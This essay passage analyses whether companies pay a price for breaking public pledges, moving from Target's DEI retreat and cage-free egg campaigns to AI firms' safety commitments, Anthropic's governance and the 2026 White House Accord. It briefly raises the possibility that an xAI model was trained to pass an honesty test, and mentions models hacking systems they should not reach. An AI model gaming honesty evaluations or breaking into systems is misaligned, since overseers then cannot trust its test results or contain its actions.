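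These losses are much larger than anything Jiang and colleagues found after missed climate targets, but not all of them were a reaction to the retreat. Target's chief executive, Brian Cornell, said the DEI decision was one of several problems and its effect was hard to isolate. People were also spending less on things they didn't need. RetailWire's *Target Foot Traffic Down for the 10th Consecutive Week Amidst DEI Fallout* (2025) notes that visits to both Target and Walmart fell by more than 5 percent in February, when consumer confidence dropped sharply. An industry veteran interviewed in *Target foot traffic is still suffering 6 months post-boycott* (Newman, 2025) also thought the company's problems went beyond DEI.

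Costco kept its DEI policies, and customer visits rose. That contrast may show that retreating was costly, but Costco neither changed its policies nor broke a promise, so the comparison can't separate anger at the policy change from anger at the broken promise.

Other companies that retreated make a better comparison. Walmart and McDonald's had cut back their DEI programmes as well. In March 2025, visits compared with a year earlier changed as follows, according to Fortune:

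- **Target:** down 6.5 percent
- **Walmart:** down 3.8 percent
- **McDonald's:** down 1 percent

All three companies had moved in the same direction on policy, but Target had publicly championed racial and social justice in recent years. If customers punished it for abandoning a more public commitment, some of the 2.7-point difference between Target and Walmart could be an inconsistency cost. Fortune reports that civil rights activists who supported the boycott saw Target's decision as a betrayal of its earlier promises.

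The difference has other possible explanations. Target's support for diversity may have attracted customers who cared more about it than Walmart's customers did, so they would have been angrier about the policy itself. Target may also have lost more sales when shoppers cut back. We can conclude only that breaking the promise probably caused part of Target's loss, not all of it. To measure that part, we would need a similar retailer with similar customers that had never made a commitment to diversity, and there may not be one.

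### Does monitoring make companies keep their word?

If companies get away with breaking promises because nobody notices, organised monitoring should help. Animal welfare groups have tried this by pressing restaurants, shops and food manufacturers to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain year, then checking whether they do. According to Faunalytics' evidence review *Tactics In Practice*, the groups look at what a company has published, ask its suppliers or rely on outside audits.

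The groups also name the companies that fall behind. In January 2026 The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal protection organisations, published a list of "Rotten Eggs" that included Krispy Kreme and Shake Shack. In August The Humane League's report *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) put Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods in a "Hall of Shame" for removing their pledges. Many companies with climate targets had done the same without anyone keeping a list of them.

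The Open Wing Alliance reports that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024, compared with the 61 percent of companies that achieved their 2020 emissions targets. More than 1,000 pledges fell due in 2025, and by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64 percent of all pledges due by the end of 2025. The rate for 2025 alone must be lower still, because the earlier pledges raise the average. Some of the companies that missed their deadlines may just be late.

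Faunalytics cautions that such figures can't prove that pressure from campaigners caused the changes. The European Union has banned the most restrictive cages since 2012, and ten American states have restricted caged eggs, so some companies would have had to switch anyway. The best evidence that the pledges themselves matter comes from a study, cited by Faunalytics, of 44 countries over 13 years. After accounting for legislation, the study linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens outside cages, or 3.5 points per 100 pledges. It doesn't show how much of the rise was due to monitoring.

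A second campaign by the same movement suggests that monitoring alone is not enough. The Better Chicken Commitment covers chickens raised for meat and has five requirements, including more space, slower-growing breeds and third-party checks. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 6 percent of the commitments due by 2025, and 76 percent of the companies concerned had publicly reported no progress.

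Higher costs are one reason. Producers resist the slower-growing breeds most, because the birds need more feed and land. But Faunalytics estimates similar overall cost increases for the two pledges: 6 to 22 percent for the chicken standard and at least 8 to 19 percent for cage-free housing. The chicken campaign is also newer, and its standard is more complicated. A company can meet some of the requirements and put off the most expensive one, whereas a cage-free pledge requires a single change that outsiders can easily understand.

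### When do companies pay?

Customers often say they would punish a broken promise. In a survey cited by Faunalytics, 46 percent of shoppers at a large American grocery chain said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the chain broke a cage-free pledge. But in another survey, 56 percent of people who buy eggs didn't know whether their grocery store had made such a pledge. Even well-informed shoppers may not do what they say, and retailers complain that people who claim to care about animal welfare often buy the cheaper product.

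The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A may break its 2016 promise to use only cage-free eggs by 2026. Its website now says it is uncertain whether it can meet the deadline because of bird flu and other problems in the industry. Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* points out that McDonald's and Starbucks were using only cage-free eggs by 2024. It also notes that Chick-fil-A consistently leads rankings of customer satisfaction. Most of its customers presumably come for the chicken and don't follow its egg purchases.

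Target's case differed from Chick-fil-A's in several ways. Target announced its decision openly, and many of its shoppers cared about diversity for their own sake. They could also easily shop elsewhere. Perhaps most importantly, clergy and activists organised them, so they could act together, as Weeks argues an audience must.

The companies that missed their climate targets faced almost no punishment. Few people knew about the failures, investors had reason to see the targets as an expense, and no organised group was ready to act on the results. Even when people find out, a company can avoid punishment if those who object still prefer its products or have no good alternative.

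Monitoring can only help people find out whether a company has broken its promise, and it works best when the promise is simple and outsiders can check it. An egg buyer's suppliers can confirm whether the eggs come from caged hens, whereas a pledge to pause AI training usually depends on the company's own tests.

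## Who could punish an AI company, and would they?

Several audiences could hurt an AI company badly, but they have little reason to do so over a broken safety pledge. Large customers could cut its revenue, and governments could stop its sales. The people who follow safety pledges most closely, such as AI safety researchers, have much less power. Removing the chief executive would be harder still, at least at Anthropic, where seven founders and an independent trust control the votes needed to do it.

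Weeks developed her account of audience costs for leaders who don't face voters, so it's a good starting point for companies. She compares removing a leader to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all take part. Officials are more likely to help remove a leader if they can safely find out who else would.

Officials who could remove a leader also have to consider what would happen to their own jobs. Ethiopia's emperor Haile Selassie promoted ministers from obscurity, and they would have lost everything if he fell. In the Soviet Union after Stalin, officials rose through the party, and nearly all those at the top kept their posts after Khrushchev fell.

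Weeks expected other governments to resist a leader's threats less often if they think his own side could remove him for backing down. She tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by estimating how likely the target was to respond with military action of its own, after accounting for factors such as military power.

| Government making the challenge | Chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
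| Democracy or single-party state | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls the security services and appointments. In a new democracy, outsiders can't tell whether people will follow the new rules until someone tests them. The estimates for military regimes and new democracies are imprecise, and the data include uses of force as well as explicit threats, so the results are only rough evidence about threats.

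For each of an AI company's audiences, we can ask whether they would notice a retreat, what they would object to, and what they could take away from the company. The answers below are judgements based mostly on Anthropic.

| Audience | Would it notice? | Most likely objection | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Mostly not | The product, if anything | Subscriptions, recommendations at work |
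| Business customers | Some would | Cost and failures | A large share of revenue |
| Investors | Yes | An expensive pledge | Money, but few votes |
| Staff | Yes | The policy, sometimes the broken word | Their work and their good opinion |
| Governments | Some officials would | Limits on what governments can do | Contracts and permission to sell |
| AI safety community | Yes | The broken word and the policy | Recruits and credibility |

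### Users and business customers

A single user who cancels a subscription costs an AI company almost nothing, but users also influence their employers. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude then push for it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Users who stopped recommending Claude could therefore cost the company more than their own subscriptions, but somebody would first have to organise them, as clergy organised Target's customers.

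Business customers hardly need to organise, because a few of them are so large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year. Anthropic warned investors that some large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

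It is less clear that corporate customers would punish a company for dropping a safety pledge. Amodei has said that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors' (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*). But a bank can want a model that won't leak its data without caring whether the developer would ever pause training, so a dropped pause pledge might not bother it. A serious failure might drive the bank away even if the developer had kept every promise.

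Customers' behavior in 2026 fits this view. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time. That doesn't rule out an audience cost, since Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had kept the pledge. But the complaints Axios reports were about money. One consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and another executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

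Customers also seem to care about quality. In an analysis of the prospectus, Zvi argues that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 because people disliked several of Anthropic's models and a rival's model was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent that quarter.

### Investors and staff

Investors are likely to hear about a retreat, but they may have disliked the pledge in the first place. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less because of this. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and "too safe". These are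 forecasts, but they are consistent with the fall in share prices when companies announced credible emissions targets.

Some investors will want caution, because an accident could destroy the value of their shares. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats safety as an operational risk that could bring legal liability, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust. These cautious investors would probably object to a careless release whether or not the company had promised to avoid it, so their objection would be a policy cost.

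Investors also had limited power to punish Anthropic in 2026 by withholding new money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 June, according to Zvi. But it had committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so it may need investors' money again. Once the shares trade publicly, unhappy investors can sell them, but a falling share price rarely shows which decision they disliked.

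Staff notice retreats sooner than outsiders do, and a company that uses its safety mission to recruit them could lose their support by backing down. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that drifting from its mission could undermine the culture it credits for its success, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Staff can also resign in public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher did so in September 2026, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". The researcher was objecting to the policy of building such systems more than to a broken promise. Acting together is harder, partly because many employees own shares that would lose value in a crisis. Fear of retaliation can also keep people quiet, as it does in Weeks's account. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could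 be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice.

### Governments

The American government can do more damage to an AI company than any other audience. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that, to be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions.

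Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February, but the penalties it suffered that month were for a different limit that it refused to drop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, explains that the company would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

An official who dislikes a commitment has no reason to punish a company for dropping it, and may punish the company for keeping it. This makes the commitment easier to drop and less credible. But different parts of the government can respond differently. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the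 full court to rehear the case. Administrations also change, and a company that drops a safeguard to please one may have to justify that decision to the next.

### The AI safety community

The AI safety community, the researchers, campaigners and commentators who study the dangers of advanced AI, is the audience most likely to notice a broken pledge and to care about it for its own sake. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum post compares Anthropic's conduct with an early company essay, "Core Views on AI Safety", and argues that the essay committed Anthropic to push for a pause if evidence suggested that AI systems would be very hard to control. It also criticises the company for never explaining clearly how it would decide to stop.

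Other critics have less trust to withdraw because they had a low opinion of the company's promises from the start. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. But she thought the policy had always focused too little on the harm that existing AI products can do.

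The AI safety community controls few votes and little revenue, so it mostly has to persuade other people to act. It can discourage researchers from joining a company or explain a complicated policy change to journalists and officials.

### Who can remove the chief executive?

The most severe punishment for a leader is to lose his job, and Anthropic's public shareholders cannot impose it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they will hold Class A shares, which together carry 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 percent. Founder LLC owns that share, and its members are the seven co-founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

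The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the Amodeis voted together, it would take four of the other five founders to outvote them.

This arrangement looks more like a junta than a personalist dictatorship. Each founder has one vote and between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some stock options, so the others would still be rich if Amodei left. In Weeks's terms, their fate does not depend on his. They may still not want to act against him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united since. They could also have agreed to the retreat that outsiders wanted them to punish.

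The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the Class F share, can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to keep the company from focusing only on profit. It is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can also remove a majority of the directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. If the trustees wanted Amodei to go, they would have to rely on the directors to remove him, or replace those directors first.

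The trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an audience designed to enforce its mission. Its trustees can talk to each other freely and would lose no money if a pause reduced profits. But Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who don't consider a pledge important are unlikely to remove anyone for breaking it.

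KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee. Weeks would regard a leader's influence over appointments as a warning sign, although the trust still elects a majority of the board.

Outsiders can read all these rules, but they can't be sure how they would work in a crisis. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic itself described the structure as having no direct precedent among public companies. Outsiders therefore face the same uncertainty as they do with a new democracy. A competitor deciding whether to trust one of Anthropic's pledges would have to guess whether the trustees would ever use their power, and whether anyone would stop them.

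OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is a good reason to doubt that formal power is enough. The directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares, then pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned.

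The board did not say it was punishing a broken safety pledge, so this was not a test of audience costs. It did show that investors and staff can act together very quickly, and that they may do so to protect a chief executive from the people with the authority to remove him. That weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. The investors and clients were apparently more worried that a board might suddenly remove a leader than that it might be unable to.

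### What Anthropic tells investors about its reputation

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks, many of them to its reputation. The company warns that its models could develop faster than its safeguards, leading to accidents and "reputational harm", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Anthropic also warns that a serious accident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation.

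These warnings are mostly about the consequences of an accident, which would also hurt a company that had never made a pledge. The warning that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation, however the courts rule, also describes a harm that doesn't depend on having made a pledge.

Other passages concern statements by the company and its leaders. Nolan counts Amodei's reputation among the risk factors. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that executives' statements have already drawn criticism from influential politicians, regulators and others in the industry. Anthropic says its positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. These consequences could follow even if its leaders kept every promise, so they come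 from speaking out, much like the belligerence cost a president incurs by making a threat.

Anthropic's warning about drifting from its mission comes closest to describing an audience cost. Its culture might suffer if staff felt the company had abandoned what it stood for. But the warning covers the mission as a whole, and a company could drop a particular pledge while persuading its staff that the mission was intact.

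The prospectus also warns about the cost of keeping promises. Anthropic tells investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up business opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the short term. Neither kind of warning shows how large the company expects the cost to be. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings who spoke to CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

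### Does the public believe safety promises?

Many Americans distrust AI, but the 2026 polls Gioino cites don't show whether they know or believe what companies have promised about safety.

- Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, a sharp rise from the year before. Trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains.
- Pew found that most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and that only a small minority expected its effect over the next two decades to be positive overall.
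- Quinnipiac found that more than three quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes.

Distrust could make an audience cost smaller, because people who never believed a pledge won't feel betrayed when a company breaks it. It could also make people quicker to believe that a company has broken its word. We can't tell from a poll about AI in general which effect is larger.

Gioino argues that Anthropic's warnings and safety policy impressed engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors, who were already inclined to trust the company, but made everyone else more afraid of AI. Her main evidence is that airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, which is suggestive but has little bearing on pledges. Amodei disagrees about why the public is hostile. He has written that people think badly of AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough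 of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

A better poll would ask people whether they had heard of a specific pledge, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, and whether they expected the company to keep it. Pollsters could include an invented pledge, since some respondents say they have heard of things that don't exist. If as many people said they had heard of the invented pledge as the real one, the real one would have had almost no public audience.

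### How to measure the audience cost directly

An experiment could measure the audience cost by adapting Tomz's survey to companies. Respondents would read about a fictional AI company, so that nobody already had an opinion of it. The company's tests show that its new model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Each respondent then reads one of four versions:

1. The company never made a pledge, and it releases the model.
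2. The company pledged not to release such a model, and it keeps the pledge.
3. The company made the pledge and releases the model anyway.
4. The company made the pledge, releases the model, and explains that a competitor has already released a similar one.

Suppose that 50 percent of respondents approve of the company in the first version, 62 percent in the second, 40 percent in the third and 45 percent in the fourth. The audience cost is the 10-point difference between the first version and the third. The explanation in the fourth version cuts it to 5 points.

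The company would gain 22 points of approval by keeping its pledge instead of breaking it, but some of that gain may come from people who prefer caution regardless of any pledge. A fifth version, in which a company that never made a pledge holds the model back, would measure that part. If 58 percent approved of that company, holding back would raise approval by 8 points without a pledge and 22 points with one, so the pledge would have added 14 points.

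The number of people needed depends mostly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *n* is the number of people in each group, *p* is the approval rate and *d* is the difference between the groups. The 7.85 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If approval is near 50 percent, detecting an effect as large as Tomz's 16 points takes about 150 people per group. Detecting 5 points takes about 1,570 per group, or 6,280 for the four versions. A study with only 150 people per group would have about a 14 percent chance of detecting a 5-point audience cost, so if it found nothing, that would be weak evidence that companies can break pledges for free.

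Researchers should also run the experiment on the people with the most leverage, such as corporate buyers and AI engineers, because the general public's approval is weak evidence of what those groups would do. Buyers could divide an imaginary budget between the company and a competitor, and engineers could say what salary they would need to work for the company. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would express the audience cost in money, so a company could compare it with the gain from breaking the pledge.

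## What happens when companies miss pledges made at summits and at the White House?

AI companies that miss joint safety pledges have faced criticism from researchers, campaigners and some politicians, but no formal penalty. It is often hard to tell whether a company has missed a pledge, because the wording is vague and nobody independent is responsible for checking.

The most prominent joint pledges are the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. All three are voluntary. A breach is easier to recognise when a pledge has a deadline, a specified action that outsiders can see, few loopholes and someone in charge of checking compliance.

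| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for publishing a safety framework | None at first; later, dates from 31 December 2026 |
| What outsiders can see | Bug bounties, public reports | The published framework | The auditor, if the company names one |
| Way out | Covers only new models more powerful than earlier ones | Each company sets its own limits and can revise them | Each company designs its own controls |
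| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody independent | The company's own auditor and board |

### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change.

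Anyone can check whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws, but a pledge such as "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" is much harder to check because it doesn't specify how much power a team needs. The July text also covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed the comparison to the best model the company itself had produced.

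Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the item described.

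The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The scores varied even more between items:

| Item | Companies that earned the point (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
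| Test for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent. That average overstates how well they did, because half of them made no audio or image models and got most of their points for having nothing to label. The other half averaged 84 percent.

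A low score is weak evidence of a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it could score zero for security. It might have a good reason for saying nothing, since details of its security could help a thief. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

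The two researchers gave the same score in 76 percent of cases before they discussed their differences. They would have agreed about 50 percent of the time if each had given points to about half the items at random. Even people who had studied the commitments closely often disagreed about whether a company had met them, and Wang and colleagues cite the ambiguous wording as a main reason. A company accused of breaking such a promise can usually offer a defensible interpretation under which it complied.

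High scores don't show that the pledge changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies also do that to advertise. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, well above those that joined later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. Scoring similar companies that never signed would help show what signatories would have done without the pledge.

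When the Biden administration announced the commitments, it said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". It created no system for monitoring whether companies kept them, and it left office in January 2025, less than three weeks after the cut-off for the scores. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the voluntary commitments, so they remained in place after the officials who had received them lost the power to punish companies for breaking them.

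### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Each framework would set risk thresholds and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

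The deadline made late publication easy to recognise as a breach, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a more complete version in August, six months late. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible violations of them.

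The August version set an unusually clear limit by saying xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher responds that the risk of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own. The next xAI model in her account, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.

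The numerical limit made xAI easier to criticise than the placeholders had, because critics could accuse it of exceeding the limit. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, much as leaders keep their threats vague. The criticism may also have led xAI to make sure its next model stayed below the limit. But that model scored only one point under it, which could equally mean that xAI had trained the model to pass the test or had been lucky.

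xAI missed the deadline but still joined later agreements. Musk signed the Accord in 2026 on the same terms as the heads of companies that had published their frameworks earlier.

Google faced a more organised reaction over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model in March 2025 but did not publish the safety documentation until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them. Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, so part of the pledge's audience did notice an apparent breach and object to it. But a politician risks little by signing a letter, and the signatories could not punish Google without persuading the government or the rest of Parliament to act.

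The letter may have made Google more careful, but it did not prevent another dispute six months later. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

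When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If she is right, users had access to that model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of the old one. Outsiders could see the jump in performance, but only Google knew which model was running, and no independent body could determine it.

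### Weakening the pledges instead of breaking them

A company can also avoid breaking a framework by rewriting it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping their promises to stop development when a model came close to a defined level of danger.

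Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but the index covers far more than xAI's late framework, so we can't tell how much the delay contributed.

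The reviewers included several researchers known for their concern about advanced AI, and a different panel might have graded the companies less harshly. Mistral also objected that the method penalises developers who release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause commitments, which depends on comparing old and new versions of companies' policies.

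Anthropic ranked first only five months after withdrawing its pause pledge. Its rivals had weakened their commitments too, so the ranking alone showed no penalty. The grades showed that the reviewers thought poorly of the whole industry. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took the rise in participation as a sign that they cared. He may be right, but he has an interest in believing this, and a company can fill in a survey without changing its policies.

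### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

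1. "Robust internal controls" to monitor its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the whole process.

The first layer includes a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Outsiders may be able to recognise a failure, because the victim of a hack can report it. But the company has promised controls intended to prevent hacking. If a model broke into another company's systems, the developer could say its controls were robust but one had failed. Critics would have to show that the controls had never been robust, which they could hardly do without the company's records.

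The auditor might have those records. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the document doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two auditors might reach different conclusions about similar controls. In the text Republic World quotes, the signatories also don't promise to publish what the auditors find.

The Accord contained no dates at first, so a company that had not hired an auditor could always say that it was about to. That changed on 3 December 2026, when officials met the signatories to discuss putting it into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

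- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will introduce its internal controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies also agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

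These dates make it much easier to see when a company has broken the Accord. A company without an auditor on 31 December, for example, has missed the deadline. The wording about the board is looser, since a company that aimed to hold a meeting in January and held it in March would have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues recommended that voluntary commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The December announcement goes some way towards specifying the goals, but a company could still claim to have minimum standards without showing them to anyone.

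Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended the White House meeting without signing. That makes Microsoft a possible comparison for the companies that signed. If neither Microsoft nor one of the signatories had an external auditor by January 2027, and customers and officials treated the signatory worse, the difference could be an audience cost, although the two companies differ in many other ways.

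### Does signing together raise the cost of backing down?

Signing a pledge together probably increases the public penalty for a company that misses a clear deadline while the others meet it, but probably reduces the penalty when several companies back down at once.

A company that is the only signatory to break a promise is easy to identify, because the others have shown that the promise could be kept. It also can't easily blame competition if its competitors kept the promise. Signatories can also help each other. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on putting safety frameworks into practice, had the six highest scores. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or companies that already took the promises seriously may have been more likely to join.

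When several companies back down, critics have to divide their attention. Suppose six companies sign a pledge and each would gain 5 by breaking it. Critics can impose a total penalty of 12, shared equally among the companies that break it. One company breaking the pledge alone would lose 12, and two would lose 6 each, which is more than the 5 they would gain. If three companies broke it, each would lose 4 and come out ahead, and if all six did, each would lose only 2. A company therefore has reason to break the pledge only if it expects at least two others to break it.

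In practice, the total penalty would vary. Some customers or employees might punish their own company however many others had broken the pledge, and a wave of broken promises might provoke a government into regulating the industry. Still, the example shows how a joint pledge could hold for a while and then collapse quickly. Four companies have weakened their pause commitments, which fits this pattern. Another, simpler explanation is that all four faced the same commercial pressure and would have changed course whatever the others did.

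Joint pledges also tend to start out weaker. Every signatory has to accept the text, so any company can object to a deadline or number it might miss. xAI put its limit on dishonesty in its own framework, and neither White House document contains anything as precise.

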